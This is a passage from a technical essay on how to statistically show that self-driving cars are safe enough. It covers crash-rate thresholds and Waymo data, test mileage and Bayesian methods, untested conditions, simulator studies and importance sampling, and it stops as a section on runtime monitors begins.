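The threshold should be a fixed number rather than "the human rate", because estimates of that rate change. Waymo put the human rate of injury crashes at 3.91 per million miles in one release and at 3.77 three months later, in June. Waymo weights the human figures by where its own cars drive, so the benchmark can change when their routes change, even if people drive as before. The benchmark also covers all drivers, including drunk ones. Sober, attentive drivers would be a stricter standard, but nobody has good records of how many miles they drive, so their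 crash rate is hard to calculate.

A confidence level means little without a stopping rule. At 95% confidence, a car exactly at the threshold should pass at most one test in twenty. But if the developer may start again after every failed test, the car has about an even chance of passing within 14 attempts, and with enough attempts it is almost certain to pass.

With every part fixed, the requirement might read:

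> The car is in fewer than 0.6 front-to-rear injury crashes per million miles when it runs a single version of its software, with no person at the wheel, on surface streets in Waymo's five cities and in the mix of areas, hours and weather that a year of taxi trips involves. To show this with 95% confidence, the developer drives the car exactly 20 million miles, and the car passes if it has six or fewer such crashes.

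The threshold is slightly below Waymo's estimate of the human rate, which is 169 crashes in 271.3 million miles, or 0.62 per million. If crashes are independent and their rate is constant, a car at the threshold averages 12 crashes in 20 million miles and has less than a 5% chance of passing the test by having six or fewer. A car that matched the Waymo fleet's rate of 0.32 per million would pass only about half the time, so its developer would want a longer test.

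### How many miles without a failure?

The arithmetic is simplest when the test allows no failures. Let $p$ be the probability of a failure in any one mile, and suppose that it never changes and that the miles are independent. The car then completes $n$ miles without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. To claim with confidence $c$ that $p$ is below a threshold $p_0$, the developer needs a test so long that a car at the threshold would pass with probability $1-c$ at most:

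$$(1-p_0)^n \le 1-c \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ \ge\ \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-p_0)} \ \approx\ \frac{-\ln(1-c)}{p_0}$$

For 95% confidence, $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3, so the test has to last about three divided by the threshold.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this calculation for road deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and 3 divided by $1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. For a car whose death rate is 20% below the human rate, which would have fatal crashes during the test, they calculated a distance of about 5 billion miles.

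A failure-free test also rejects many good cars. A car with half the permitted failure rate passes only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of it passes 74% of the time. Developers can improve these odds by allowing some failures in a longer test, provided that they fix the number in advance. For a limit of 3 failures per million miles and 95% confidence:

| Failures allowed | Miles needed | Chance that a car with half the permitted rate passes |
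|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 million | 22% |
| 1 | 1.6 million | 31% |
| 5 | 3.5 million | 57% |
| 10 | 5.7 million | 77% |

### What 271 million miles show

Waymo's total is now close to the 275 million miles that seemed out of reach in 2016. Its cars still haven't passed Kalra and Paddock's test, which requires those miles to be free of deaths and the car to stay the same. Waymo's comparison groups deaths and serious injuries together, and its software changed along the way. But the distance is long enough to support firm conclusions about events more common than deaths.

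Waymo's percentages imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. The true rate is uncertain because the count is so small. An exact 95% Poisson interval, the kind Waymo uses for crash rates, runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, which corresponds to a reduction of 85% to 99% if the human benchmark is right.

For single cities the evidence can be much thinner. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in these crashes for three cities, because its cars had none there:

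| City | Miles driven | Crashes expected at the human rate | Upper limit on Waymo's rate per million miles (95% confidence) | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Atlanta, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 15% chance of the same perfect record.

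The benchmark is the part most open to criticism. People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate of injury crashes on the assumption that 32% go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust for the time of day, and its cities have almost no snow. The benchmark also leaves out freeways, so the comparison doesn't measure how safe the cars are there, where they entered closed lanes in 2026. Analysts also object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026).

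The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, checked Waymo's results independently. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It counts crashes that a person would typically report to the police, and finds 68% fewer for Waymo than for human drivers. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human one. The researchers had to judge whether each crash qualified. For example, they included any in which an airbag deployed, but excluded any in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. For injury crashes they found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure, which makes it unlikely that Waymo's choice of methods produced its main result.

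IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive, and the other companies don't publish their mileage. So nobody outside those companies can check whether they meet even a well-worded per-mile requirement.

Crash rates also miss dangerous behaviour that doesn't lead to a crash. The incidents behind Waymo's recall over stopped school buses involved no known collisions, so they would not appear in any of these figures. A regulator who cares about such incidents has to count them as a separate type of event.

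### How a software update weakens old evidence

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that engineers can support a reliability claim about one version of the software only with tests of that version, and that each new version needs some driving on the road. Waymo's school bus problem, for example, began with the August 2025 release, so no amount of driving before that release could have revealed it.

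If every software release reset the mile count to zero, few companies could finish a test. Waymo drove about 17 million miles a month in the spring of 2026, and at that pace 275 million miles would take 16 months. The old miles also still provide some evidence, since most of the software usually stays the same.

Bayesian inference can give them some weight. Engineers start with a prior, a probability distribution for what they believe about the failure rate before the test, and update it with the results. But nobody can justify a complete distribution for a rate as low as one death in 100 million miles. When a test produces few failures or none, the conclusion depends heavily on the details of the prior that engineers made up.

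*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) presents conservative Bayesian inference, a method that Lorenzo Strigini and others had earlier developed for systems such as nuclear protection equipment. Engineers state only their degree of belief $\theta$ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal $\varepsilon$, which is stricter than the threshold $p_0$. Infinitely many prior distributions fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

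If the test has no failures, the least favourable distribution puts probability $\theta$ on the goal itself and all the remaining doubt just above the threshold, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to tell from a safe one. After $n$ failure-free miles, the probability that the car meets the threshold is then at least

$$c = \frac{\theta\,(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta\,(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)\,(1-p_0)^n}$$

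and solving for $n$ gives

$$n \approx \frac{1}{p_0-\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}$$

Zhao and colleagues also call $c$ "confidence", but they mean the probability that this car is safe enough, given the prior belief and the test, not how often the test procedure gives a correct bound.

Suppose the threshold is the human death rate and the goal is a rate 100 times lower. Engineers who are only 10% sure that the car meets the goal need 476 million miles without a death to become 95% sure that it meets the threshold. Engineers who start about 50% sure need roughly 275 million miles, and those who start 90% sure need 69 million. If they start 95% sure, the formula requires no driving.

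The argument therefore depends on how well the engineers can justify $\theta$. Being 90% sure that a car is 100 times safer than people is a stronger claim than the one the test is meant to establish. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple backup system that stops the car in an emergency, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) concludes that choosing Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify less driving on real roads. The formula supports this conclusion, because any reduction comes from the prior evidence. The method also requires much more driving than the RAND study once people die. After 43 deaths, with the same 90% belief, it requires 79 billion miles rather than 5 billion.

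For a software update, the engineers add their degree of belief that the new version is no worse than the old one. If the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death and they were 90% sure that it met the goal, the new version needs this many more:

| Belief that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

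A doubt of 1% means more than a month of driving by Waymo's whole fleet. In the last row, the new version needs 170 million miles, more than the 69 million that the old version needed from scratch, because the engineers began with a 90% belief that the old version met the engineering goal. In this calculation they hold no such belief about the new version and know it only by comparison with the old one.

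The same method applies when the conditions change but the software does not. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven through a winter and now faces a summer with fewer difficult scenarios. In their example, the engineers are 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous, and a thousand failure-free winter scenarios provide as much evidence as about 120 summer ones.

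### One limit for each condition

A single limit on the overall failure rate can fail even when the software, the weather risks and the test are all unchanged. Suppose the following car has these failure rates:

| Condition | Failures per million miles | Share of miles in city A | Share of miles in city B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 1 | 80% | 50% |
| Rain by day | 4 | 15% | 30% |
| Rain at night | 20 | 5% | 20% |
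| **All conditions** | | **2.4** | **5.7** |

The totals are weighted averages, for instance $0.8 \times 1 + 0.15 \times 4 + 0.05 \times 20 = 2.4$ failures per million miles. If the requirement limits the total to 3, the car meets it in city A and violates it in city B, although it drives equally well in both.

A limit on the total also lets improvements in easy conditions offset a decline in hard ones. An update that halves the failure rate on dry roads and raises the rate in night rain from 20 to 28 leaves the total in city A at exactly 2.4. In city B, the same update raises the total from 5.7 to about 7.1.

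With a separate limit for each condition, say 1.5, 5 and 25, the car passes in both cities, and the update fails because it exceeds the limit for night rain. Anyone who knows the mix of conditions in a third city can also use these limits to calculate a limit on the total there.

Setting a separate limit for each condition requires more testing. To have an even chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that a true rate of 20 is below a limit of 25, engineers need about 2.2 million miles of rain at night. In city A, the car would have to cover 43 million miles of ordinary driving to collect them. Engineers can shorten this by sending cars out when it rains after dark, which is legitimate because the limit applies only to that condition. But with too many categories, each ends up like Atlanta, with a perfect record that establishes little. It makes sense to separate conditions whose failure rates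 are likely to differ a lot and whose shares of driving vary from place to place.

### Measuring perception against people

For perception, the event itself is hard to define. If a camera system misses a car in heavy rain, we have to decide whether the car was visible enough that the system should have detected it. Boyue Caroline Hu, Rick Salay, Krzysztof Czarnecki, Marsha Chechik and colleagues use human eyesight as the standard, a rule stated in the title of their 2022 paper, *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*.

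In one approach, researchers show people ordinary pictures and versions that software has altered, for instance by adding blur or changing the brightness, to find how large a change can be before it affects people's answers. Smaller changes shouldn't affect the vision software either. One version of this requirement is that the software must stay as accurate on the altered pictures as on the originals. The other is that it must give the same answers for both, right or wrong, which engineers can check without knowing what each picture shows.

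The method's requirement defines the event as a wrong or changed answer, the unit of exposure as a picture, and the population as every alteration that people can cope with. Hu and colleagues collected answers from about 2,000 people for eight kinds of alteration and applied the resulting requirements to 13 image classifiers. They found weaknesses that other test methods had missed.

These programs named the object in a single picture, which is a very different task from tracking a braking car through rain. Human eyesight is also a debatable standard for a car. People crash in fog because they can't see, and it is reasonable to expect a car with radar to do better. The requirement works best as a minimum for the cameras, and engineers still have to relate it to the distance error the controller can tolerate.

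### "Unreasonable risk" in the UN regulation

In June 2026 the countries that share vehicle rules under a 1958 United Nations agreement voted on a regulation on automated driving systems. The United Nations (2026) sent it to member governments on 30 July as draft Regulation No. 185. It takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it can't be in force before the end of January 2027.

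According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety throughout the product's life and must show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible. They must also demonstrate that the automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor and report its performance once it is on the road.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the negotiations, reports that Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the drafts of the regulation rely more on safety management, monitoring and the safety case than on strict pass/fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The UN has also drawn up a companion regulation for countries outside the 1958 agreement, such as the United States. It requires tests in simulation, on tracks and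 on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft avoids any single performance figure.

The UN regulation, too, appears to set no maximum crash rate, test mileage or confidence level. Its standard of comparison is a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal to treat this driver as a general concept and leave manufacturers to explain how they apply it, with no approach presumed better than another. The draft guidance also advises manufacturers on defining the operational design domain and deciding which occurrences to report once a vehicle is in use, but it creates no new obligations.

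The European Union's existing rule for fully automated vehicles, available on EUR-Lex, likewise requires manufacturers to document that their systems are free of unreasonable risk. It gives an indicative figure of one death per ten million hours of operation, but manufacturers may use other measures. At an average of 30 mph, this is one death in 300 million miles, or about a third of the American rate in 2013.

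Leaving out the number makes sense because a single worldwide limit would treat the same car differently in city A and city B. But "unreasonable risk" also leaves the event, the unit of exposure and the population unspecified. Two manufacturers could both claim to match a competent and careful driver while counting different crashes on different roads. Neither could look up that driver's crash rate, because nobody records how many miles such drivers travel. The approval authorities could let manufacturers choose the values but require every safety case to state all six parts, so that others can repeat the calculation.

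## What can be shown about conditions in which the vehicle was never tested?

Test results alone can't put an upper limit on a vehicle's failure rate in conditions that the tests left out. Suppose engineers have spent years testing a car that follows another car on dry and wet roads, but never in snow. Imagine two versions of its software, one that brakes as reliably in snow as in rain and one that detects no cars when it snows. The two behave identically on dry and wet roads, so they would produce any given test record with the same probability.

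A statistical procedure could use this record to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate in snow. For the limit to be correct with 95% confidence for every possible car, it must be correct for the version that always fails in snow, so the procedure must return 100% at least 95% of the time. The good version produces the same record, so the procedure returns 100% just as often for it, and another million miles on dry roads would not change that.

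Machine learning has the same problem. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) notes, following the computer scientist Shai Ben-David, that learning can be impossible when the conditions of training and use don't overlap. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reviews impossibility theorems that usually examine common assumptions in pairs, because one plausible assumption may not be enough.

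Any limit below 100% therefore depends on an assumption that the tests can't supply. Engineers can choose from several such assumptions, some of which are much easier to support with evidence than others.

### The same conditions in a different mix

The mildest assumption is that only the frequency of each condition changes. For example, the car fails equally often in night rain wherever it drives, but some cities have more night rain. Statisticians call this covariate shift. *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) describes it for machine-learning software, where the frequency of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same.

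Let $t_c$ be the share of test miles in condition $c$, $u_c$ its share of miles in use, and $f_c$ the failure rate in that condition. If no condition is more than $B$ times as common in use as in testing, then

$$p_{\text{use}} = \sum_c u_c f_c \ \le\ B \sum_c t_c f_c = B\,p_{\text{test}}$$

The car from the previous section has separate failure rates for dry roads, daytime rain and night rain. Engineers test it in city A, where it fails 2.4 times per million miles, and want to use it in city B. Daytime rain is twice as common in city B and night rain is four times as common, so $B$ is 4 and the limit is 9.6 failures per million miles. The true rate in city B is 5.7. The limit is loose because it is calculated as if every condition had become four times as common. But it requires only the overall failure rate in city A and a value for $B$, not the failure rate in each condition.

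That value depends on how finely the engineers divide the conditions. Suppose heavy rain at night makes up 0.5% of miles in city A and 10% in city B. If the engineers give this condition its own category, $B$ rises to 20 and the limit to 48. If they keep a single category for all night rain, the limit stays at 9.6 but may be wrong, because night rain is heavier in city B and the car may fail in it more often than it did in city A.

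Snow never occurred in testing, so its ratio has a zero in the denominator and $B$ is infinite. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* rules this case out by assuming that every condition that occurs in use also occurs in training. Without that assumption, engineers can only limit how much the car drives in snow. If 0.1% of its miles are snowy and it might fail once in each snowy mile, snow could add 1,000 failures per million miles, more than 400 times the tested rate.

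Engineers who don't know $B$ might still believe that the new mix is no more dangerous than the old one, as in the winter and summer example by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues. There, 200 failure-free summer scenarios give 84.4% confidence that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in a thousand. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to about 89.9%, but further winter driving would help less and less, up to a limit that depends on the engineers' initial beliefs. They believe summer is no more dangerous than winter because 9% of summer scenarios are adverse, compared with 14% in winter. This is reasonable evidence, but a car with a particular weakness for bright glare could still do worse in summer.

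### Allowing for a shift of limited size

Ordinary conformal prediction uses recorded errors to set a limit on the error in the next drive, assuming that the distribution of errors stays the same. Robust conformal prediction gives a guarantee that holds as long as the new distribution is within a distance $r$ of the old one.

One way to measure distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. With 99 recorded drives, the error at position 95 in the sorted list covers at least 95% of drives like the recorded ones. If the total variation distance is at most 3%, the probability of staying below any given error can fall by at most 3 percentage points. So the engineers use position 98 instead, which covers 98% of drives under the old distribution and at least 95% under the new one. In general, they need

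$$\frac{k}{N+1} \ \ge\ 1-\alpha+r$$

where $k$ is the position, $N$ the number of recorded drives and $\alpha$ the allowed failure probability. If $r$ reaches $\alpha$, no position is high enough, however many drives they record.

Total variation can handle a new condition if it is rare. If 3% of drives are snowy and the rest are as before, $r$ is at most 3%. But this bound allows for an unlimited error on every snowy drive, so it provides no evidence that the car is safe in snow.

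Another distance limits how much each error can grow. If the new conditions add at most $\varepsilon$ to any error, engineers add $\varepsilon$ to the old limit. This could cover driving entirely in snow, but engineers would need to know how much snow adds to the errors.

Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, use the second kind of distance to plan a car's path among moving obstacles. Their software predicts where each obstacle will go, draws a region around the prediction, and plans a path that avoids all the regions. The size of a region depends on how wrong the predictions tend to be. To estimate these errors as conditions change, the researchers trained a generative model to produce typical errors for any average sideways speed of the obstacles, which the car can observe. They then enlarged the regions by a margin for the difference between generated and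 real errors.

They tested this in a simulated two-lane corridor with two obstacles. In the original conditions, both obstacles drive almost straight. In ten new environments, they move towards the middle of the road and, in the later ones, across it. The target was for all the regions to contain the obstacles' true positions with 90% probability.

A planner that used errors from the original conditions collided often when it planned its path only once, at the start. Planners that used generated errors without the margin also had some collisions. Planners with the margin reached the 90% target in all ten environments and had almost no collisions. Replanning at every step improved all the planners, even those whose regions were too small. With 500 to 1,000 generated errors, each step took less than half a second.

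The guarantee requires the right margin, and Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know the size of the shift without some prior knowledge. They estimate the margin from an environment's own data when they have it, and otherwise from pooled data from the most similar environments. Pooling adds the assumption that similar sideways speeds lead to similar errors. The experiment favours that assumption, because the generative model was trained on every second environment. Of the other five, four lie between two training environments and one is a single step outside their range. The guarantee also requires the planner to find a safe path at every step. The researchers leave for future work any shift caused by the car's own driving, for instance when others react to it.

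### Conditions between the tested ones

Many conditions, such as rainfall, vary continuously. Engineers can limit the error a car could make between tested values if they assume something about how its performance varies with the condition. Suppose the largest distance error in tests was 0.6 metres in 5 mm of rain per hour and 0.8 metres in 10 mm. If engineers assume smoothness, for example that each extra millimetre changes the error by at most 0.1 metres, the error can't exceed 0.95 metres anywhere in between. If they assume monotonicity, meaning that more rain never makes the error smaller, it can't exceed 0.8 metres in any rain lighter than 10 mm per hour. Two tests can't establish either assumption. Monotonicity would fail, for example, if a camera performed worse in drizzle than in steady rain, which might happen because the wipers run only now and then in drizzle.

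*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent safety tests that rely on a smoothness assumption. A car that passes a test case is assumed to be likely to pass similar cases too, and the riskier the case, the fewer others count as similar. In a test where another vehicle cuts in, the initial gap and relative speed define the case, and the braking that the tested car needs determines the risk. The general formula includes a probability of hidden failures near a passed case, but the cut-in example sets this probability to zero, so a pass certifies all the similar cases purely by assumption.

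### Every blend of clear and foggy

Engineers who have access to a neural network's weights can calculate how it responds between two tested images instead of assuming that it responds smoothly. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) did this in *Testing Between the Test Cases* for small networks that steer a car from camera images in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The car travelled at a constant 20 mph on two roads, a highway and a city arterial. For each road, the researchers trained one network in clear conditions only and another in a mixture of clear conditions, fog, night and low sun.

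At each of many positions along the road, the simulator rendered a clear image and a degraded one from exactly the same viewpoint. The researchers then defined a family of blends:

$$x(s) = x_{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_{\text{degraded}} - x_{\text{clear}}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

At $s=0$ the image is clear, and at $s=1$ it shows the fog, darkness or low sun at full strength. Bound propagation takes a range of values for $s$ and calculates, layer by layer, a range that contains every steering command the network could give for those values. This steering range can be wider than the true one. To tighten it, the researchers split the range of $s$ into 16 parts and calculated a steering range for each.

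They also needed a limit on how much the steering may deviate. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.16 metres, which leaves 0.67 metres (2.19 feet) on each side. At speed $v$ and with wheelbase $L$, a constant steering error $\Delta\delta$ moves the car sideways in time $T$ by

$$y = \frac{v^2 T^2}{2L}\,\Delta\delta$$

The researchers chose $T = 1.85$ seconds to fit the laps on the highway, which gives a tolerance of about 0.84 degrees. At each position, they took the difference between the network's steering on the blended image and on the clear one. The bias is the average of these differences along the road, and a network passes if its bias stays within the tolerance for all blends. They used the average because brief errors in opposite directions largely cancel out in the car's path.

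They then compared these results with three simulated laps in each condition. Excluding clear conditions, where the bias is zero by definition, there were 12 cases. The calculation agreed with the laps in ten of them, including all five in which the car left its lane. In the other two, the network with mixed training kept the car in its lane on the arterial in fog and at night, but failed the calculation. Here the calculation let the strength change independently at each of 133 positions, about 14 metres apart, and some patterns raised the bias to 1.18 and 1.21 times the tolerance. Fog doesn't normally change like this, so the two rejections resemble the false alarms that a loose environment model produces.

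Ghalan and colleagues give most weight to two other cases, both of them on the arterial with the network that had trained only in clear conditions:

| | Fog | Low sun |
|---|---|---|
| Bias at full strength, as a multiple of the tolerance | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Worst bias at any single strength | 1.01 | 1.87 |
| Strength at which it occurs | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Laps at full strength | Left the lane every time | Left the lane every time |

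A check at full strength alone would have passed the network in both conditions. Ghalan and colleagues say the car left its lane because the bias was worse at intermediate strengths. But the car drove those laps at full strength, so the network never received an image with a strength of 0.41 or 0.60. At full strength its bias was well within the tolerance, and the car left the lane anyway. The calculation was therefore right in both cases, but apparently for the wrong reason. The laps are evidence that the criterion can miss failures, but they don't show that intermediate fog is more dangerous than full fog.

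The criterion could miss failures in several ways. A car that steers too far left in one bend and too far right in the next can leave its lane twice with an average bias of zero. The tolerance also assumes that the full 2.19 feet is available, although this network strayed by up to 1.37 feet on the arterial even in clear conditions. The result for fog is so close to the limit that a bias of 1.01 would be within the tolerance if $T$ were 1.83 seconds instead of 1.85.

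A blend of two images may not look like any real condition, either. Fog reduces contrast exponentially with distance, so it hides distant objects much more than near ones. If full fog leaves 1% of a distant car's contrast, fog of half the density leaves 10%, but an equal blend of the clear and foggy images leaves about 50%. The network might steer quite differently on the blend than in the half-density fog. The researchers had found such a difference when they tried a standard formula for fog, which matched the simulator's foggy images fairly well. The network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's, so they abandoned the formula.

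Engineers could test the finding by rendering fog at intermediate densities and driving through it. Ghalan and colleagues describe their evidence for failures between test cases as preliminary and plan closed-loop tests of intermediate conditions. So far, they have shown how four small networks respond to every blend of certain pairs of images, which no number of laps could show. The method can't cover a degraded condition, such as snow, without a rendered image of it. It also excludes rain, because CARLA draws rain with a random element that a blend of two images can't represent.

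### How badly do driving models cope with new conditions?

Whether assumptions about similar conditions are realistic depends on how driving software behaves when conditions change. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests this in CARLA with 100 pairs of routes. The two routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one presents a familiar situation and the other a changed version of it. The changes cover 17 new types of scenario, such as animals crossing the road, oddly parked cars, and a lead car that brakes hard with its brake lights off. Any difference in results within a pair should come from the change.

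The success rate of seven learned driving models, each run three times, fell by an average of 22.8% relative to the familiar routes. SimLingo, a model that combines vision and language, fell from 79% to 55%. A rule-based program adapted to the scenarios and given perfect information about its surroundings still succeeded on 95% of the changed routes, so the scenarios weren't impossible.

The size of the drop depends on what the change requires of the car. This table gives averages for the four models that did best on familiar routes, using a score that combines success with penalties for driving errors:

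| What the changed route requires | Example | Average drop in score |
|---|---|---|
| A new kind of behaviour | Waiting at a completely blocked road | 54% |
| Steering around something unfamiliar | An unusual obstacle in the lane | 34% |
| Slowing for something unfamiliar | A lead car without brake lights | 7% |
| Nothing, because the change is irrelevant | Roadworks beside the road | 4% |

For the following car this is fairly encouraging, because its main task is to slow down. But some small changes had extreme effects. One model scored 100 when passing roadworks and 0 after the researchers removed the traffic cones and left only the large warning sign, even though the simulator gave it the exact position of every object. All four models went from around 100 to 0 when faced with a wall across the road, including one with a laser scanner that could measure the distance to the wall. In most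 of these scenarios, the wall had a picture of a road on it. Such results seriously weaken the assumption that a car that passes one case will pass similar ones, because a change that looks minor to a person may remove the only cue the software uses.

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) measured the effect of each condition separately. They described each environment by five factors: rural or urban, season, weather, day or night, and whether the car meets other cars or animals. They trained networks mostly in a single environment, such as a rural road on a dry summer day with other cars, and then changed one, two or three factors. They tested each setting with 100 drives of less than seven seconds each in VISTA, a simulator that builds its scenes from recordings of real roads.

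| Change | Average drop in success |
|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31% |
| Day to night | 31% |
| Cars to animals | 10% |
| Dry to rain | 7% |
| Rural to urban and day to night | 29% |
| Spring to summer and day to night | 81% |

Testing each factor separately can make a combination look more or less harmful than it is. If the first two changes in the table acted independently, together they would cut success by about 52%, but the measured drop was 29%. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that city lighting may partly make up for the darkness. Other combinations were far worse than either change alone.

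More changes to the environment didn't always lower the success rate. A network that used image features from CLIP, a large pretrained model, succeeded in 87% of drives after one change, 85% after two and 89% after three. A similar network without such features fell from 100% in its own environment to 63%, 56% and 49%. A large drop between seasons may partly reflect a lack of training data, because the networks trained in spring and fall appear to have learned from only five recordings and one recording respectively, while the main summer networks had 14.

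Neither study estimates a failure rate for commercial cars. Both tested research models in simulators, using changes the researchers chose. Unusual conditions may cause only a minority of crashes. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of autonomous vehicles' crashes involved neither unusual road conditions nor dangerous behaviour beforehand. But most driving also takes place in ordinary conditions, so this figure doesn't show that unusual ones are safe.

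### Testing rare events more often

Some conditions are missing from test records only because they are rare, and engineers know roughly how often they occur. In that case they can simulate the rare events much more often than they happen and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. If $p(x)$ is the probability of scene $x$ on the road and $q(x)$ its probability in the test, the estimated failure rate from $N$ simulated scenes is

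$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x_i)\,F(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

where $F$ is 1 if the car fails and 0 otherwise. Suppose a lead car brakes dangerously in one scene in 10,000, and engineers make this happen in half of their 10,000 simulated scenes. Each of these scenes gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If the follower crashes in 50 of them and in no others, the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.0002/10,000, or one in a million scenes. Ordinary sampling would need about a million scenes to produce even one crash.

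The method can go wrong if the test rarely includes a type of scene that is fairly common on the road. A single failure in such a scene would have a huge weight and could change the estimate completely. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, avoid this by drawing a share $\alpha$ of the scenes from the region where they expect failures and the rest from the original distribution. No weight can then exceed $W = 1/(1-\alpha)$. With confidence $1-\beta$, the true failure rate is at most

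$$\hat{p} + \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7W\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the weighted results. The better the test concentrates on the failures, the smaller $V$ becomes.

In one example, a car brakes behind another. The researchers started with a set of gaps and speeds that should be safe if the car brakes at 8 m/s², then simulated braking at only 3 m/s². Collisions occurred in a small region at the edge of the set, with a probability of 0.845%, estimated from 100 million ordinary runs. Ten times as many runs brought the limit almost ten times closer to this value with importance sampling, and about three times closer with ordinary sampling. The gain was much smaller for a drone that had to stay within certain heights. After a million runs, the limit was 1.38% with importance sampling and 1.43% without, against a true rate of about 1.37%. The researchers'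 software had located the drone's failures less precisely.

The 0.845% failure rate assumes that all starting gaps and speeds in the set are equally likely, which is probably not true on any road, and that the simulated motion is correct. Importance sampling takes $p(x)$ as given, so an error in the assumed frequency of dangerous braking carries over to the estimated crash rate.

Liu and colleagues apply the method to whole traffic scenes in the second part of their proposed test. They model ordinary traffic on recordings of human drivers and add human errors by making simulated drivers sometimes overlook a nearby vehicle. They adjust how often these errors occur until the simulated mix of crash types matches real statistics. During a test, their software picks the vehicle that poses the greatest danger at each moment, makes it behave dangerously more often, and weights the result. Liu and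 colleagues call the resulting crash rate unbiased, but it is unbiased only relative to their traffic model. If the model has no rolling road blocks, $p(x)$ is zero for every scene with one, and such scenes contribute nothing to the estimate whatever $q$ is. The test also leaves out failures of perception, because it examines the car's decisions and assumes that its sensors and other software work properly.

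### From the simulator to the road

Most of this evidence comes from simulators, so it needs one more assumption before it applies to a real car. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a review of research on this problem, defines the reality gap as the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding run in the real world. The gap can come from the models of the road, the traffic, the sensors or the car's own motion. If engineers could repeat every simulated scene in reality, they could account for it with a simple inequality:

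$$P(\text{fails on the road}) \ \le\ P(\text{fails in simulation}) + P(\text{passes in simulation but fails on the road})$$

Simulation can make the first term on the right very small, but bounding the second requires real driving. To show with 95% confidence that the second term is below one in a million, engineers would need about three million real scenes with no such disagreement, as many as they would need to test the car directly. The track tests by Fremont and colleagues, in which a few cases that were safe in simulation turned out to be unsafe, were far too small for this. A disagreement in even one scene in a thousand would make the second term a thousand times the one-in-a-million target, however small the first term was.

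Engineers can do less real driving by assuming that the gap between simulation and reality has a few separate causes and measuring each one. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares four kinds of test that use real parts to different degrees: pure simulation, simulation with a physical vehicle in the loop, mixed reality, and real-world driving. Putting a real vehicle in the loop can reveal errors in the simulated brakes or steering, but it misses sensor noise and changes in lighting if the images remain virtual.

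For the following car, engineers could compare real and simulated braking distances on a wet track, and separately compare the camera's errors in real and simulated rain. They would still have to assume that the two sources of error don't interact in a way that neither comparison would detect. For snow, they would need measurements of grip and camera errors in real snow, even if they never tested the car following another one through it.

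## How can a vehicle tell that its environment model no longer holds?

The assumptions behind a guarantee can become false during a trip, for instance when rain turns to snow. Engineers therefore add runtime monitors, which check the assumptions while the car is driving. Detecting a false assumption can give the car time to slow down, keep a larger gap or stop.

### Why monitoring the requirement is not enough

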